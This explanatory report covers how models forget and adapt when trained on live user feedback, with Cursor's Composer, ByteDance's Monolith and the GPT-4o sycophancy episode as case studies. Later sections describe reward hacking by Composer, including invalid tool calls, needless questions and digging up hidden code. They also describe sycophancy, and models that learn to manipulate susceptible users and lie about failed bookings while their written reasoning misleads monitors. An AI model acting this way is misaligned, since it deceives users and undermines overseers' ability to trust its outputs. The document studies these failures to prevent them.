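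A model with two weights might have the gradients g_old = (2, 1) on an old lesson and g_new = (1, −3) on a new one. Their inner product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a gradient step on the new lesson with η = 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.01. Training on both lessons at once would use the sum of the gradients, (3, −2), whose inner product is 4 with the old gradient and 9 with the new one, so both losses would fall. This is why a network can learn two tasks together but forget the first when it learns them in turn.

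Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who devised the backward transfer measure, also proposed a remedy based on this inner product. Their method stores some old examples and computes g_old before each step. If the inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the new gradient. With a single old lesson, the corrected gradient is

g_new − [(g_new · g_old)/(g_old · g_old)] g_old,

which here is (1, −3) + 0.2 × (2, 1) = (1.4, −2.8). A small step in this direction leaves the old loss almost unchanged and makes 98% as much progress on the new lesson. But if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would remain to learn from. A user who reverses an earlier preference can produce a conflict of this kind.

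A system can also check whether new data conflicts with existing behaviour before training on it. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) selects documents partly by how much their gradients overlap with parameter changes to which the original model's behaviour is sensitive. The same test could flag user feedback that risks disrupting existing behaviour, but it would also flag a valid correction to a deep-seated fault.

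### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets unimportant weights move freely and holds important ones near their old values. It adds a penalty to the new loss:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ, called the Fisher information, is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to that weight. It is large when a small change in the weight would change the output a lot.

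With a single weight, the effect is easy to calculate. Let the old optimum be 0 with importance 4, the new optimum be 1 with a curvature of 1, and λ be 1. The total loss is

½(w − 1)² + ½ × 4w².

Its slope is (w − 1) + 4w, which is zero at w = 0.2, so the weight moves only a fifth of the way towards the new optimum. If the weight's importance were 0.1, it would move to 0.91.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain what such a penalty protects. If rewards vary by at most B and answers have up to H tokens, the average reward on an old task can change by no more than

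B√(H × KL/2),

where KL is the average divergence per token between the old and new models on that old task. For answers of 100 tokens scored from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 0.1. When the weights change only slightly, this divergence is approximately ½ΣFᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², which has the same form as the EWC penalty. EWC can therefore limit drift on old tasks without keeping the old data.

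The penalty needs two extra numbers for each trainable weight, its importance and its old value. Each set of numbers takes up about 16.4 gigabytes if all of Qwen3-8B is trained, or 44 megabytes if only a rank-8 adapter is. The importance values also have to be computed from data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) uses MMLU, a public set of exam questions, which avoids storing conversations but may not protect abilities that the questions don't exercise, such as a polite tone.

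EWC can also make a model rigid. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) adds the importance from each task to a running total, so storage stays constant. If ten lessons each add an importance of 4 to the weight in the example, the total is 40, and the next lesson moves the weight by only 1/41, or 0.024. Halving the old total before each addition would keep it below 8 and let the weight move by about 0.11, but would protect older lessons less.

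Published results may understate what EWC can do. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) finds that the usual code estimates each weight's importance crudely, and that better estimates would probably improve many reported scores. An estimate that takes little extra computation can still work well, however. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses squared gradients that the optimiser has already stored, and this performed slightly better than the standard calculation in three continual learning tests.

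After each task, Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, marks the weights that moved furthest and penalises further movement of those weights during later tasks, which avoids calculating importance. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five visual reasoning tasks in turn. The strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method averaged 70.1% accuracy just after each task and 55.9% after all five, while CPO averaged 69.7% and 67.3%. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2% at the end, so the choice of weights matters. The main comparison leaves out EWC, and CPO relies on clear boundaries between tasks. A live service would have to use something else, such as each new release, as a boundary.

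### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into each new batch, which brings sequential training closer to training on everything at once. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses how much replay is needed in a simplified setting where the model is a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. If supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, uses only examples of the new behaviour, the best-fitting model gives the old one no weight. If a fraction λ of the examples show the old behaviour, the best-fitting model gives it weight λ, so if 5% of the examples are old, the old behaviour would keep a weight of only 5%.

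Real models should do better than this when the request shows which behaviour is appropriate. A model can learn to reply with one word when told "YES or NO only" and to give a full answer to a question about mushrooms. The calculation is more worrying when identical requests call for different answers, such as when one user wants bullet points and another hates them. Replay then produces a compromise, and a note about each user's preferences is a better solution.

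Developers commonly limit replay of old examples to a fixed share of the new data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) caps it at a fraction ρ of the new task's examples, so with ρ = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 new lessons would include at most 100 old ones. A stream without task boundaries also needs a rule for what to keep. Reservoir sampling adds the nth lesson to a full store of m lessons with probability m/n, and if the lesson is added, it replaces a random old one. If the store holds 1,000 lessons, the 50,000th has a 2% chance of getting in, and every lesson seen so far is equally likely to be in the store. Rare but important skills need reserved places, because a random sample will contain few examples of them.

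Replay becomes less efficient as experience accumulates. Lin and colleagues point out that the model has to rehearse more and more data, and that modern models have already been through several stages of training, each with abilities worth preserving.

When the old examples are users' conversations, replay also creates a privacy problem. The store may contain medical questions or company code, and each replay makes the model more likely to memorise them. If a user asks for deletion, the service must remove the conversation from the store and deal with its influence on the weights. Replaying one user's conversations to train a shared model would also break the separation between users.

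A service can avoid much of this by rehearsing general abilities on public prompts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair step of this kind. After supervised finetuning on a new skill, the model answered general-purpose prompts and learned to match the original model's probabilities for those answers. For a model trained on science questions, this raised the average score on earlier abilities from 53.4% to 60.2% and barely changed the science score (66.2% to 66.0%). The original model scored 65.5% on the earlier abilities, so the repair recovered a little over half of the loss. This repair can't restore lessons learned from users, because the original model never had them. Retaining those lessons still requires stored examples, preferably anonymised notes or synthetic conversations that teach the same point.

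### Limiting the size of each update

A low-rank adapter restricts how the weights can change. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on programming and maths. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less than full finetuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities and kept the model's answers more varied.

Later tests support this trade-off, but they also show that LoRA can still cause forgetting. When Lin and colleagues varied the rank, learning rate and other settings, those that allowed more learning generally caused more forgetting, until the settings became so aggressive that learning declined too. In their single-fact test, LoRA caused far more forgetting than sparse memory did.

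The learning rate may matter more. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models to match the probabilities of larger teachers. In the Llama experiments, average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate. With the more reliable of their two losses, the lower rate did not sacrifice accuracy on the new task.

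A low learning rate can limit how well a model learns a new task. In supervised finetuning experiments, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained at a lower rate forgot less but never matched the new-task score of those trained at a higher rate, even with more training. These models imitated sampled answers, whereas Piskorz and colleagues' models learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which carry more information per token. A lower rate is still worth trying first because it requires no new data or storage.

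### Training on the model's own answers

A model may also forget less if it learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Among models with similar scores on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while supervised finetuning caused substantial losses.

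To find out why, the researchers trained a small network to label digits as even or odd and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), the divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. The change in parameters weighted by Fisher information, which resembles what EWC penalises, explained only 58% in the digit experiment.

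Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model. Suppose a user wants a formal greeting, and the model writes "Hey" with probability 0.6, "Dear" with 0.3 and "Good morning" with 0.1. If training rewards either formal greeting equally, the nearest solution keeps their ratio, giving "Dear" 0.75 and "Good morning" 0.25. This policy's divergence from the original is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Imitating examples that all begin with "Good morning" would raise it to ln 10, or about 2.30, without satisfying the user any better. Researchers have proved that, under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient training reaches the closest successful policy.

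Forgetting depends more on how close the solution is to the original network than on the training method. On the digit task, supervised finetuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels that differed least from the original network's predictions.

Chen and colleagues also found that models forgot less with reinforcement learning, in tests on four Llama and Qwen models. Removing the explicit KL penalty usually made little difference, which suggests that the benefit came from on-policy data. Answers generated once by the original model weren't enough, but generating new ones before each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, so a feedback system may not need to collect new data after every gradient step.

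In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues apply self-distillation to expert demonstrations by giving the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, a demonstration instead of a user's reaction. They compared this with supervised finetuning on the demonstrations, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 65.5% on earlier abilities before training.

| New skill (score before training) | New skill after supervised finetuning | New skill after self-distillation | Earlier abilities after supervised finetuning | Earlier abilities after self-distillation |
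|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (32.1%) | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use (42.9%) | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions (30.1%) | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

A single model also learned the three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones. However, the average scores obscure some losses. After science training with self-distillation, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, a drop that users would notice. The method also took about four times as long as supervised finetuning, and it didn't help a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak a teacher.

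*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from self-distillation on a sequence of four tasks. With a frozen teacher, the maths score first rose from 32.7% to 56.4%. After further training on science, tool use and coding, maths fell back to 34.4%, and tool use had dropped to 9.9% from 48.9% before any training. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, improved maths less at first, but the final model scored above the original in every category.

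Self-distillation may have done worse because of its teacher. A teacher that has seen a particular solution favours its wording and format, even when many other answers would succeed, and the student learns that wording and format along with the skill. Wang and colleagues prove that this generally moves the model further from its starting point than success requires. They also found that a fast-changing teacher did more harm. With training on maths alone, updating the teacher a little after every step gave an average score of 65.3%, while replacing it every ten steps and freezing it in between gave 72.9%.

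Averaging the weights from before and after maths training reversed part of the damage. One version, which kept only the 16 strongest components of the change in each weight matrix, raised a logic score from 74.5% to 79.4% but lowered the competition maths score from 56.4% to 50.2%.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, as it did in Luo and colleagues' visual tasks. They argue that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting well only when the old and new tasks are similar. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had drifted almost equally far from the original by another measure, but one had retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

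Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent benefit from on-policy data once they held the learning rate and loss constant. This does not necessarily contradict *RL's Razor*, because their on-policy and off-policy students both learned to match the same teacher, whereas the earlier comparisons let the two methods settle on different solutions. On-policy data probably helps most when it lets the model find a solution near its current behaviour, and less when a teacher has already fixed the target. For user feedback, this favours rewarding acceptable answers that the model already gives, and measuring drift on both old and new prompts.

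### Losing the ability to learn

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of picture apart. In an earlier version of the study, accuracy on a new task fell from 89% near the start to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the level of a linear network. Forgetting can't explain the fall, because each test covered only the task the network had just been trained on.

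A network that is losing its ability to learn can show several warning signs. Some units become inactive, outputting zero for almost every input. In networks with the common ReLU activation, such a unit receives no gradient and can't recover by itself. Weights also tend to grow, so a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. The remaining units may come to duplicate each other, which leaves the network fewer distinct features to build on.

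Continual backpropagation preserves a network's ability to learn by repeatedly replacing a small fraction of the least useful units. A unit's usefulness is a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output. This also gives it a usefulness of zero, so the method protects new units for a while to keep them from being replaced again immediately.

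Evidence for this effect in large language models is still limited. The 2026 study of scale and plasticity described earlier found the effect but tested only small models. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check on current models. Self-distillation reached 69.5% on science questions when it started from the original model, and 65.7% when the model had already learned maths. With GRPO, the scores were 59.1% and 56.4%. These small gaps could be early signs of lost plasticity, but chance or interference from the maths training could also explain them.

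Tests with user feedback have been too short to show whether repeated updates make a model lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested three preferences over 1,500 interactions, but a shared model with a new checkpoint every two hours would go through more than 4,000 updates a year. Lost plasticity is therefore a greater concern for shared models than for a personal adapter that learns a few dozen preferences.

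To test whether a deployed model has lost some of its ability to learn, a developer can teach the same new lesson to that model and to a copy of the original, with the same settings. If only the deployed model learns slowly, the developer can remove any EWC or KL penalty and try again, since a strong penalty also slows learning. If learning is still slow, the developer can start a new adapter or reset inactive units. The test should come first because a new adapter may not help. New adapters didn't stop the fading in Kongsilp's assistants, where bad or scarce lessons were the likelier cause.

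### Problems specific to human feedback

Most of these experiments used large sets of varied examples, but feedback from one user is often narrow and repetitive. Lin and colleagues write that repeated gradient steps are especially likely to damage general abilities when a model learns a preference from one message. Mixing lessons about different topics in each batch reduces the risk but delays the first update.

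*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and shows that supervised finetuning can cause forgetting even when every example is correct. If the examples share a style, fitting that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical answers that didn't include the reasoning. With supervised finetuning, average output fell from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, output averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. A system that learns from "too long" complaints runs the same risk if it trains the hidden reasoning along with the visible answer, so it should apply those complaints only to the text the user saw.

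A model should forget some lessons. When a user who liked short answers starts asking for detail, EWC and replay both hold the model back towards the old preference. In the one-dimensional example, the weight would move only a fifth of the way towards the value that fits the new preference. The replay store should record whose preference each lesson expresses and when, so that the system can stop replaying lessons that a new preference replaces. Removing a lesson's influence is harder with EWC, because a running total of importance combines every lesson. Keeping changeable preferences in notes or a personal adapter, and protecting only general skills in the shared weights, avoids most of the conflict.

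A model can also lose its safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that finetuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions made them more willing to answer harmful requests. After training on one popular dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from answering under 1% of harmful requests to answering about 16%. In later work, they argued that a refusal depends heavily on its first few tokens, so training that changes how answers begin can weaken it. Training on feedback such as "just answer the question" can change those first tokens, even when the user's question was harmless.

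User feedback also pushes the model directly towards answering harmful requests, because people complain about justified refusals and praise compliance. Every training run should therefore replay harmful requests with refusals, along with similar but harmless requests with answers. Without the harmless requests, the model may learn to refuse too often. Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect when correcting the labels on refusals made their reward model less inclined to favour helpful answers. Safety needs a separate test, because in an average score a gain in knowledge can hide a rise in harmful answers.

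### From symptom to remedy

Several faults look alike from outside, so a developer should check the lessons themselves before adding protection to the weights.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answers get worse straight after an update | The update was too large, or the batch too narrow | Lower the learning rate, mix topics, and penalise drift on general prompts |
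| One old lesson disappears after a similar new one | Their gradients conflict | Replay the old lesson with the new one, or store them as separate notes |
| New lessons take more and more complaints to learn | Penalties are too strong, or the model has lost plasticity | Remove the penalties, then compare with a copy of the original model |
| The model returns to a preference that the user has dropped | Replay or EWC is protecting an outdated lesson | Retire the old examples and reset the personal adapter |
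| Answers get shorter and reasoning gets worse | The model has learned the style of its lessons | Train only on the visible answer, and replay examples of long reasoning |
| The model answers more harmful requests | Finetuning has weakened refusals, or the judge rewards compliance | Restore the last safe checkpoint, correct the judge, and replay refusals with harmless counterparts |
| Scores rise for several updates and then collapse | The teacher is changing too fast, or bad lessons are accumulating | Freeze the teacher between refreshes and check recent lessons by hand |

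## Coding assistants and other products that learn from live users

Coding assistants are well suited to learning from live users because programmers react to suggestions many times an hour, and their editor can record what happens to the code afterwards. Cursor, a code editor that became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), has described in detail two systems that learn this way. Tab predicts the next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests.

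### Cursor Tab

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

GitHub Copilot, an earlier assistant, reduced bad suggestions with a separate filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter combined 11 pieces of information, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues think the score probably estimated the chance of acceptance. They used rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions to train Tab itself to decide when to show nothing, so that the decision could use what the model had learned about code.

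At the average rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in the one and a half to two hours between training steps, though many lead to no suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, programmers who had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54 instead of 75. These figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

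### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended live training to this larger model.

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes detect the simulation. Live training avoids both problems by using real projects and real users. Each cycle has five steps.

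1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which the editor chooses the model.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens of interaction into rewards.
3. A training run uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. The team tests the new version on several sets of tasks, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
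5. If no score has fallen significantly, the new version replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data come from the version that Cursor is updating. Even then, the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch. Older data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Programmers usually respond within an hour of an edit, which suits Cursor's five-hour cycle. Longer tasks will suit it less. If an agent works for ten hours before anyone looks at the result, Cursor may have replaced the model twice by the time the feedback arrives. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge finished work.

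They tested live training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The gains from live training of Composer 1.5 look modest beside those from a new model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor built Composer 2 from an open model, Kimi K2.5, through further pretraining and reinforcement learning. The comparison is only rough, because a benchmark score and a complaint rate measure different things.

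### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. Both are examples of reward hacking.

Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, which in a basic policy gradient has the same effect as giving them a reward of zero. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a valid attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is lower than the zero for an invalid call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also earns −1, a valid attempt has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

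In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit seemed risky. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

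Tab also receives a reward of zero for doing nothing, which is appropriate because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion. But someone who gives Composer a task expects it to be done. A small penalty for each question, say 0.1, could discourage needless ones. With the rewards above, an edit with a 50% chance of success has an expected reward of 0. If the user's answer would raise that chance to 90%, the expected reward would rise to 0.8, so the agent should ask. If the answer would raise the chance only from 90% to 92%, the expected reward would rise by 0.04, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should go ahead with the edit.

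Both hacks exploited gaps in what the reward penalised, but even a reward without such gaps may not show which step of a long task went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company tackled this problem in a later model. In a task with hundreds of tool calls, one attempt to use a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the mistake. For that turn only, it then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities the model gave with the hint. This method closely resembles the directive signal in OpenClaw-RL, although Cursor describes using it in a training run and doesn't mention hints drawn from live users.

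### What a company's A/B test can show

An A/B test can show that a new version caused a change because it assigns users to versions at random. A large service can also detect very small effects. If 10% of messages to Composer originally expressed dissatisfaction and the reported 3.13% fall is relative, the new share would be about 9.7%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting that change would take about 142,000 independent messages per arm, which a product of Cursor's size can easily collect. But Cursor published neither sample sizes nor error margins, so outsiders can't tell how precise its figures are.

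The test also compares whole versions of Composer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The new version responded faster, and people may complain less simply because they wait less. To measure how much the feedback contributed, Cursor would need to test a third model that had received the same amount of extra training on ordinary tasks.

The test also cannot show that the measured outcome is the right one to measure. Baumann and colleagues' coding sessions showed that developers can keep more of an agent's code even when it contains more security vulnerabilities. A short test will miss a vulnerability that someone discovers six months later.

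### Recommendation systems that update every minute

Recommendation systems have learned from live users for much longer than chatbots have. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance built to predict users' reactions, such as clicking on an advertisement or liking a video.

Monolith's models have two kinds of parameters. Dense parameters form a neural network that contributes to every prediction. Sparse parameters are tables with a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each user, video or other item. The tables make up most of a model, which is usually several terabytes, but a vector changes only when its user or item appears in the training data.

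Monolith creates a training example by matching the data it used to make a recommendation with what the user did next. The two arrive in separate streams, which a program joins using a unique key for each request. Because someone may buy a product days after seeing it, the program keeps older records on disk until the matching action arrives.

People ignore most recommendations, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored ones. This makes the model overestimate the chance of a click, so the system has to correct its predictions. Suppose the true chance is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and the sample keeps one in ten ignored recommendations. The odds in the training data are then 10 to 49, and the model predicts 17%. Dividing the predicted odds by ten restores the 2%.

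One group of servers trains the model while another answers requests. About once a minute, the training servers send the other group only the vectors that have changed. If 100,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers change in that minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. The dense parameters change more slowly, so ByteDance copies them only once a day, when traffic is low.

The training servers save a backup only once a day, so a server failure can lose up to a day's learning. Liu and colleagues accept this because failures are rare. If each of 1,000 servers has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users spread evenly across the servers, each failure loses one day's feedback from about 15,000 users.

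To measure the effect of update frequency, the researchers replayed a week of public advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two days into short periods and tested the model on each period before training on it. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

| Approximate time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
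|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours added 0.24 points, updating hourly added another 0.12, and updating every 30 minutes added only 0.02 more. This experiment gives little reason to expect much more from updating every minute, though Liu and colleagues recommend the shortest possible interval.

The benefit was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over seven days compared with batch training. The batch model may have been more out of date than the one in the replay, but the paper doesn't explain why the results differed. The live test didn't compare update intervals, so it can't show how much the minute-by-minute schedule contributed.

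This design doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. Monolith predicts clicks, so each click is a training label, but a chatbot's developer has to interpret a reply such as "thanks for trying". Monolith's fastest updates also change vectors for particular users and items, whose closest equivalents in a language model are personal adapters and memory layers. A language model's shared weights are more like Monolith's dense parameters, whose updates reach users only once a day.

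### When users approved of a worse ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

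OpenAI trained GPT-4o in separate updates rather than continuously. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates since the model's launch in May 2024, each with new post-training. The April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. Changing only the weights can therefore reverse which answer training encourages.

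OpenAI's tests before release gave mostly good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good.

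OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called its fuller analysis an early assessment. Neither statement isolates the effect of the ratings, so they may have caused most of the sycophancy or only added to it.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

A controlled experiment had already shown that training a model on user approval can lead it to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with especially high or low ratings from simulated users. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings, as it would in a live product.

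The researchers first tested four situations in which the users rewarded bad behaviour.

| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Users wanted support for harmful habits. | It encouraged violence, theft and drug use. |
| Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. | It falsely confirmed the booking or discouraged the trip. |
| Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. | It left out the risks, so more of them went ahead. |
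| Users expressed political opinions. | It agreed strongly, even with extreme ones. |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already been through safety training. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

Not every user would realistically reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users to 2% in the conversations about harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged their habits, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It gave opposite answers to two nearly identical users, one described as easily convinced and the other as independent. The effect did not depend on explicitly describing the first user as gullible.

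Training on user ratings favours a model that gives harmful answers only to susceptible users, because this earns the highest average rating. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate harmful answers +1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that always gives good advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that always gives harmful answers averages −0.96. A model that gives each group the answers it rates highly averages 1. An A/B test based on ratings would show this targeted harm as a small improvement.

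Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed the harmful behaviour. Even when every training user had rewarded bad behaviour, the model's scores often barely changed, and when only 2% of users had, the scores matched the original model's. Such tests don't include the cues that trigger the harmful answers. To find the problem, a developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training, including the information the model had about each user.

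When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful answer by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even though the training had not included any written reasoning. A monitor that takes such reasoning at face value could miss the manipulation.

These results come from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations are unrealistic. In the conversations about trying something harmful, for instance, users who followed the bad advice always had a good experience. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen in real products. Personal adapters could make the problem worse, because a susceptible user's approval would train a model that serves only that person.

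### Testing remedies

Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety examples into the training data. Even at up to 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could reassure a developer without making users safer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In other tests, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful answers, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

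In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested delaying ratings until evaluators had seen a plausible simulated outcome of the model's advice. In simulations of choosing products, restaurants and courses, this produced more helpful models than immediate ratings did, and a study with people had a similar result. The method should help with false bookings, since travellers would learn that they had no ticket, but it would help less with political flattery, which may never lead to an outcome that the user regrets.

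Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested another approach in 2025. During finetuning, they added the internal activity associated with sycophancy, so the weights needed to change less to produce sycophantic answers. Once they stopped adding it, the models were less sycophantic than after ordinary finetuning. The experiment used prepared examples, so it doesn't show whether the method works when live users keep rewarding flattery.

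Some products already use delayed signals. Cursor measures whether edits remain in the codebase, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Longer delays make a reward harder to exploit, but they also make updates less accurate because the data is older.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will notice when the model doesn't help, so their reactions can alert developers to each hack.

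The GPT-4o case partly supports them. User feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days of the wider release, after its own tests had missed it. But the A/B test had also involved real users. Their use of the model revealed how it behaved, yet they did not identify the behaviour as a fault, and their approval was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model.

Composer's history supports the argument less than it might seem to, because Cursor detected the unnecessary questions by monitoring the editing rate, and simulations can be monitored too. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor found that the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Automated monitoring tools helped the team find both hacks before users were involved.

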